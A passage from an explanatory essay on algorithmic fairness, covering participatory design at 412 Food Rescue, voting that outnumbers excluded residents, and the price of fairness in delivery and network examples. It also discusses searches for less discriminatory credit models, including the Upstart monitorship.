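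Their reasons are understandable, but knowing the process is a poor requirement for voting on who should benefit. A client who has never heard of 412 Food Rescue may still know that a pantry runs out of food on Thursdays or that nobody can reach it by bus. Requiring such knowledge of the process would also let a delivery firm leave out residents of E because they have no experience of its service.

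Calling a project "participatory" guarantees little. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that projects using the label vary widely and lack a shared set of principles. An organization could use it for anything from sending out a questionnaire to handing over part of the decision.

### Answers that depend on how someone asks

People may not have settled priorities for a designer to collect. One staff member at 412 Food Rescue emphasized income and poverty when assigning points to factors, but travel time when choosing between pairs of recipients. The staff member was thinking about the daily work of finding drivers when comparing pairs, and about ideals when assigning points. This person chose the model based on the pairs, which gave less priority to equity.

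Another participant made the opposite choice, preferring the handwritten rule even though it predicted only 76 percent of their answers to new questions and the learned model predicted 90 percent. The participant thought policy ought to follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions. We can't tell which version is right from how accurately each predicts a person's choices if that person thinks some of the choices were mistakes.

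This instability is a weaker objection than it may seem, because several participants said the exercises helped them work out what they believed. While writing a rule, one participant who had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones concluded that size shouldn't matter. But whoever designs the questions can influence the answers. A firm that asked only "Would you pay more so that vans can go to E?" would probably get a different result from one that asked which zones a fair service should reach. Using two methods and showing people where their answers conflict, as Lee and colleagues did, at least makes that influence visible.

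### When the people affected are outnumbered

Voting can also produce the exclusion that consultation was supposed to prevent. Suppose the delivery firm invites ten residents from each zone to choose between keeping service in A to D only, at the current price, and serving all six zones by adding 5 cents to each order in A to D. If people vote for their own interests, the 40 residents of A to D outvote the 20 from E and F, who still have no service even though the process was open and everyone had an equal vote.

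The Borda rule wouldn't help them, because with two options it gives the same result as a majority vote. Adding a compromise, such as service every second day in E and F, may not help either. If the 40 rank the current plan first, the compromise second and full service last, and the 20 rank them in reverse, the current plan gets 80 points, the compromise 60 and full service 40.

The food project avoided this partly because its participants agreed on a lot, with every group giving priority to poorer areas. Each donation was also a separate decision, so an organization that had waited longer could move up. When a choice is permanent, such as where to put a clinic, the people who lose out don't get another chance.

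Changing the vote weights can protect a minority, but somebody has to set them, and the participants in Pittsburgh gave the most weight to the people who already ran the service. One volunteer noticed that staff put little weight on food access, income and poverty, which the volunteer considered the most important factors. The volunteer still called the algorithm fair, because everyone had helped to create it, but trusted the organization less. It would be safer to keep some questions out of the vote. For example, a city could guarantee every zone a minimum level of service and let residents decide how to provide it.

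Consultation can also defeat a plan that would have reduced inequality. Lee and colleagues mention software that Boston commissioned to schedule school start times. Its designers wanted to reduce racial disparities, but they overlooked other things that mattered to families, and the city dropped the plan after public opposition. Asking families earlier might have revealed those constraints in time to work around them. It might also have given families who benefited from the old schedule an earlier chance to defend it. Officials would have needed to separate objections about constraints the software had missed from objections by people who stood to lose an advantage.

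## What serving the excluded costs

A firm that could serve everyone by giving up a dollar in every thousand it earns would struggle to defend leaving people out. A firm that would go bankrupt could defend it easily. People who disagree about cost objectives, service floors and welfare weights disagree partly on principle, but in any particular case much of the argument is about how large the sacrifice would be. Researchers call this the price of fairness: the share of the best attainable value of the objective that is given up to meet a distributional constraint. If P is the best value without the constraint and Q the best value with it,

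price of fairness = (P − Q) / P.

For the six-zone delivery firm, covering every zone lowers the objective value from 995 to 910, or by 8.5 percent. Adding only zone E lowers it by 2.5 percent.

### Near-ties and steep costs

Both prices are low because E and F lose so little. An optimizer drops a zone whether it loses a cent or ten dollars per order, so a map of the excluded zones doesn't show what including them would cost. When many plans are nearly as good as the best one, some of them will often spread the service much more widely at little cost.

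The same constraint can be ruinous when margins are thin. At $3.90 an order, serving everyone requires only a modest sacrifice. If revenue per order falls 13 percent, to $3.40, the firm can earn $290 a day without the constraint but loses $140 a day if it serves everyone. The constraint then costs $430 a day, or 148 percent of the profit the firm could have earned, and the firm can't survive that loss.

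The price also rises when capacity is fixed, because adding one zone means dropping another. Suppose the firm has vans for exactly four zones.

| Zones served | Daily earnings | Price of fairness | Black residents reached | Other residents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | $995 | None | 26% | 92% |
| A, B, C, F | $905 | 9.0% | 57% | 73% |
| A, C, D, F | $620 | 37.7% | 61% | 70% |

The last plan, the closest to proportional coverage, reaches only 1,000 more Black residents than the plan above it, but it costs another $285 a day because it replaces profitable zone B with barely profitable D. If a city insisted on the closest possible match, the cost would be four times that of a near miss. Some residents would lose out as well as the owners, since the second plan takes service from the 10,000 residents of D to give it to the residents of F.

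In the small example from Asudeh and colleagues, touching exactly equal numbers of lines in each color also cut the total sharply, from 11 to six, a 45 percent reduction.

### The worst case for two people, and for a city

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, asked how high the price can go. They measure efficiency as the sum of everyone's benefit and compare the largest possible sum with the sum under two standards of fairness. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Proportional fairness picks an allocation from which no change would bring percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. For n people, the price is at most

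- 1 − 4n / (n + 1)² under max-min fairness
- 1 − (2√n − 1) / n under proportional fairness.

With two people, the first formula gives 1 − 8/9, or 11.1 percent, and the second gives 8.6 percent. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) later lowered the second figure to 6.7 percent. With five people, the 2011 limits are 44.4 and 30.6 percent.

An example from the 2011 paper shows how such losses arise. Three communication links lie end to end, and each can carry one unit of traffic. Three short routes use one link each, and two long routes each use all three.

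| Rule | Each short route | Each long route | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 1 | 0 | 3 | None |
| Proportional fairness | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 27% |
| Max-min fairness | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 44% |

Each unit of traffic on a long route displaces three units on short routes. Max-min fairness still gives the long routes an equal share, and the fraction of total traffic lost reaches its upper bound for five users. Proportional fairness also serves the long routes but gives them a smaller share because they displace more traffic.

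The limits rest on two assumptions: each person would get the same maximum benefit if the system served only them, and any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. When maximum benefits differ, the loss in total benefit can be larger. The limit in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* is highest when one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little.

The second assumption often fails in delivery. Suppose one van can spend the day serving either of two distant villages, for a benefit of 1. If it tries to serve both, it spends most of the day driving and each village gets only 0.05. Splitting each day equally therefore loses 90 percent of the total benefit. Bertsimas and colleagues use an example like this to show that the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100 percent even for two people. But if the van serves the villages on alternate days, each averages 0.5 and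 the average total stays at 1. Taking turns or drawing lots supplies the missing mixtures of allocations, so a large apparent loss may only mean that nobody considered a rotating schedule.

These limits offer little reassurance about a whole city because they approach 100 percent as the number of people grows. For 60,000 residents, the max-min limit is above 99.9 percent. The limits also don't apply to the six-zone firm, which chooses whole zones and counts only its own earnings. If customers in E gain more from deliveries than the firm loses there, adding E benefits society overall but still reduces the firm's earnings by 2.5 percent.

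The estimated efficiency loss from fairness also depends on which plan the fair one is compared with. Flight delays cost American passenger airlines about $10 billion in the year to September 2008, and researchers had designed schedules that would cut the total dramatically. Regulators never adopted most of them. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute this to fairness concerns, since some airlines would have ended up worse off than before. Comparing a fair schedule with one that the airlines would block exaggerates the efficiency lost to fairness.

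### Three vans, five vans and a simulated city

Amazon's 2016 map prompted Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service*, to estimate the price for same-day delivery by simulation. About 500 customers a day place orders in an imaginary city with two regions. The firm must accept or refuse each order at once and deliver what it accepts within four hours. In one version of the city, Region 1 is far from the depot. In the other, both regions are equally far away, but Region 1 places only 100 of the 500 orders. The software learned from simulated days to maximize

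(1 − α) × share of all orders accepted + α × share accepted in the worse-served region.

At α = 0, only the total counts. The table compares that policy with the one at α = 0.5.

| Region 1's disadvantage | Vans | Orders served per day | Price of fairness | Orders accepted in Region 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3 | 231.8 → 219.6 | 5.3% | 27% → 43% |
| Distance | 5 | 342.9 → 341.1 | 0.5% | 61% → 66% |
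| Few orders | 3 | 248.5 → 233.1 | 6.2% | 5% → 46% |
| Few orders | 5 | 369.8 → 348.3 | 5.8% | 59% → 66% |

The third row is the most striking, because the firm goes from accepting almost no orders from Region 1 to accepting nearly half, with a loss of only 6.2 percent. The burden fell mostly on customers in Region 2, where the firm accepted 62 percent of orders before the change and 47 percent after it. A manager who reported only the 6.2 percent loss would omit the effect on these customers.

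Cruder methods sacrificed far more orders. One alternative accepted orders first come, first served, but refused any from a region that had already reached a set acceptance rate. In the third setting it served 140 orders a day, a loss of 44 percent, and accepted only 28 percent of Region 1's orders. Another reserved one or two of the three vans for Region 1 and served even fewer orders in total. The better method lost about a seventh as much and served the disadvantaged region better, because its software could plan the whole day around both total orders and regional fairness. A large loss under a crude rule therefore doesn't show how many orders a firm must give up to serve every region.

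Chen and colleagues also simulated a full year in which demand responded to service, as in the 2025 model of same-day delivery. When customers expected the firm to accept at least 70 percent of orders, the fairer policy was serving more of them by the end of the year. Fairness would then increase service in the long run, and even a manager who cares only about profit would want the fairer policy. But the researchers chose how strongly customers respond, and they ran this test only in the second setting, where fairness already required almost no sacrifice in service.

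The simulations count orders, so they can't show how profit would change if the added orders cost more to deliver. They also don't model the racial makeup of regions. They are still decent evidence that coverage can be much more even with only a single-digit percentage loss in orders when the same vans can move between regions.

### Losses for the people a rule is meant to help

In the rides-to-court simulation by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, splitting the rides equally between Black and white residents reduces the number of extra court appearances by 2.7 percent. This loss falls on people who risk arrest, so it is harder to dismiss than the same percentage loss to a firm's owners. Even so, only 19 percent of the 144 Americans the researchers surveyed chose the plan that kept the most people out of jail.

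A rule can also do harm without helping anyone. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assume that diabetes screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5 percent, which in their data covers 93 percent of Asian patients and 76 percent of white patients. If a hospital had to screen the same share of every group, about 85 percent, it would test white patients with risks as low as 1 percent and turn away Asian patients with risks of up to about 2.5 percent. Members of both groups would be worse off. The example has no fixed budget, so turning patients away doesn't free places for others.

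The rates are equal in both cases, but Black residents gain something from the rule in the case with the rides. This is a reason to state whose benefit counts for how much, as advocates of welfare weights recommend, before imposing a formula for equal shares.

### Two credit models that make the same number of mistakes

A lender usually chooses among models rather than maps, but near-ties matter just as much. Suppose 150 Black applicants and 600 white applicants would repay a loan. One model refuses 30 of these Black applicants and 20 of the white ones. Another refuses 10 Black applicants and 40 white ones. Both refuse 50 people who would repay, so if the loans are alike and both models approve the same number of people who default, the lender earns the same from either. But the first model refuses 20 percent of the Black applicants who would repay and about 3 percent of the white ones, while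 the second refuses about 7 percent of each group.

The lender's price of fairness is zero, although 20 more white applicants are refused loans they would have repaid. They have a complaint, but it is hard to see why it should count for more than the complaint of the 20 Black applicants whom the first model would have refused.

Computer scientists call the existence of many equally good models *model multiplicity*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that because of it, nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative. If so, the effects test is much less burdensome for lenders than they fear.

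Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a way to check whether a less discriminatory model exists. The lender first sets limits on two kinds of error, refusing people who would repay and approving people who would default. The method then searches for the linear model (one that adds up weighted features into a score) with the smallest gap between groups within those limits. It either returns a better model or certifies that no linear model is better on that data. A lender could use this certificate if asked to prove that no less discriminatory model exists, which matters for the dispute over who should have to search. Gillis and colleagues applied the method to real consumer-finance data and found that lenders' models can discriminate unnecessarily under common conditions.

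A certificate that covers only linear models doesn't rule out a better model of another type. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) therefore proposes comparing different types of model as well as variations on one type, and uses mortgage lending as its test case. A lender that only adjusts its existing model might overestimate the cost of fairness because it never tried a type of model that would have lowered that cost.

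How a lender searches for a fairer model can affect the loss in performance as much as it did for the vans. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested whether tools that explain a credit model's predictions help lenders find less discriminatory models. Dropping the features that the tools identified as driving a gap did not produce fairer models, and it often made predictions substantially worse. Automated searches across many models did reduce the gaps. These results are further evidence against deleting suspicious data as a remedy, even in a setting where deletion is at least practical.

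Accuracy is also a poor measure of what a lender gives up. Suppose refusing a good borrower costs $1,000 in lost earnings, and approving one who defaults costs $6,000. A new model that approves 30 more good borrowers and six more who default makes 24 fewer mistakes but loses the lender $6,000. A study that reported only accuracy would show an improvement and miss the loss. Gillis and colleagues' method partly addresses this by limiting each kind of error, but a lender would still have to specify what each error costs.

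### Alternatives that disappear on new applicants

It is much easier to find a fairer model for last year's applicants than for next year's. Once a lender knows who repaid, it can always write a rule that would have approved exactly those people, but that rule would be useless for judging new applicants.

Ordinary searches have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a lender tries 20 models, all of which would in the long run approve 60 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants, a gap of 10 percentage points. It tests each model on 400 applicants from each group. Chance would typically move the measured gap by about 3.5 points. If the models' errors were independent, the best-looking model would show a gap of only 3 or 4 points, but the gap would return to about 10 when the lender used it. Testing every model on the same applicants would make the errors less independent,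 which would usually shrink the false improvement but not eliminate it. The remedy is to retest the chosen model on applicants whose records the lender set aside before the search.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer and Raghavan (2024) find that formal definitions of a less discriminatory algorithm face fundamental difficulties without such held-out data. They conclude that a definition can't be purely quantitative and has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search for less discriminatory algorithms, but offer evidence that these limits are weak. So a lender can't be expected to find every better model, but the difficulty of searching is a weak reason not to try.

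The dispute over Upstart, a company whose software assesses borrowers for lenders, shows how hard it is to apply such a standard. After advocacy groups criticized its use of information about applicants' education, Upstart agreed in 2020 to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor. The monitor searched for less discriminatory models, but when the arrangement ended in 2024, the two sides still couldn't agree on whether an alternative performed well enough to meet Upstart's business needs.

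This was a disagreement about t, the share of earnings that the effects test can require a firm to give up. It was also partly about noise, because a small measured difference in performance may not be real. Cooperation and access to the model weren't enough to settle either point. A lender and its critics would do better to agree on the largest acceptable loss, and how to measure it, before anyone sees the results.

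Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* describes the search for alternatives as a priority for the company from the beginning. In adversarial debiasing, one model predicts whether applicants will repay, and a second predicts their group from the first model's output. Training penalizes the first model when the second is accurate. A heavier penalty narrows the gap between groups but usually reduces the accuracy of the repayment predictions, so the method produces a range of models from which the company must choose. Upstart believes that its approach improves fairness while keeping its assessments accurate, but its description of its own product can't settle the question that it and the monitor left unresolved.

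### What the firms' own records would show

Private firms hold most of the missing evidence. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), researchers interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending about how financial institutions test their models. They found a basic level of anti-discrimination practice that is largely absent in other industries, but firms vary widely in how they test for discrimination and look for alternative models. Two lenders could therefore both report that they searched and found nothing, even though one compared thousands of models and the other removed a few features.

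A lender's records could show which models it tried, how much each would have earned, and whether the differences in profit stayed the same on later applicants. If many fairer models would have earned within a fraction of a percent of the most profitable one, a refusal to switch would be hard to defend under the effects test. If every fairer model reduced profit by 10 percent, the lender would have a stronger case for keeping its current model, and people who wanted wider access to credit would have a stronger case for asking taxpayers to help pay for it.

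For Amazon, the equivalent evidence is the cost of adding each excluded ZIP code to routes that already passed nearby. Amazon never published that cost, but its quick reversal over Roxbury suggests it was affordable. A cost of a few cents per parcel would support a minimum level of service funded by the company, while several dollars would favor a public subsidy or slower, less expensive delivery.

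Even the firms lack some of the evidence. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, just as the delivery firm never learns how many orders E would place with good service. The lender can estimate repayment from similar people it approved, but the estimate is weakest for applicants unlike any of its customers. It could test its cutoff by approving a small random sample of people just below it and tracking how many repay. Some would default, and the lender would have to accept those losses to learn how much its rule harms others.
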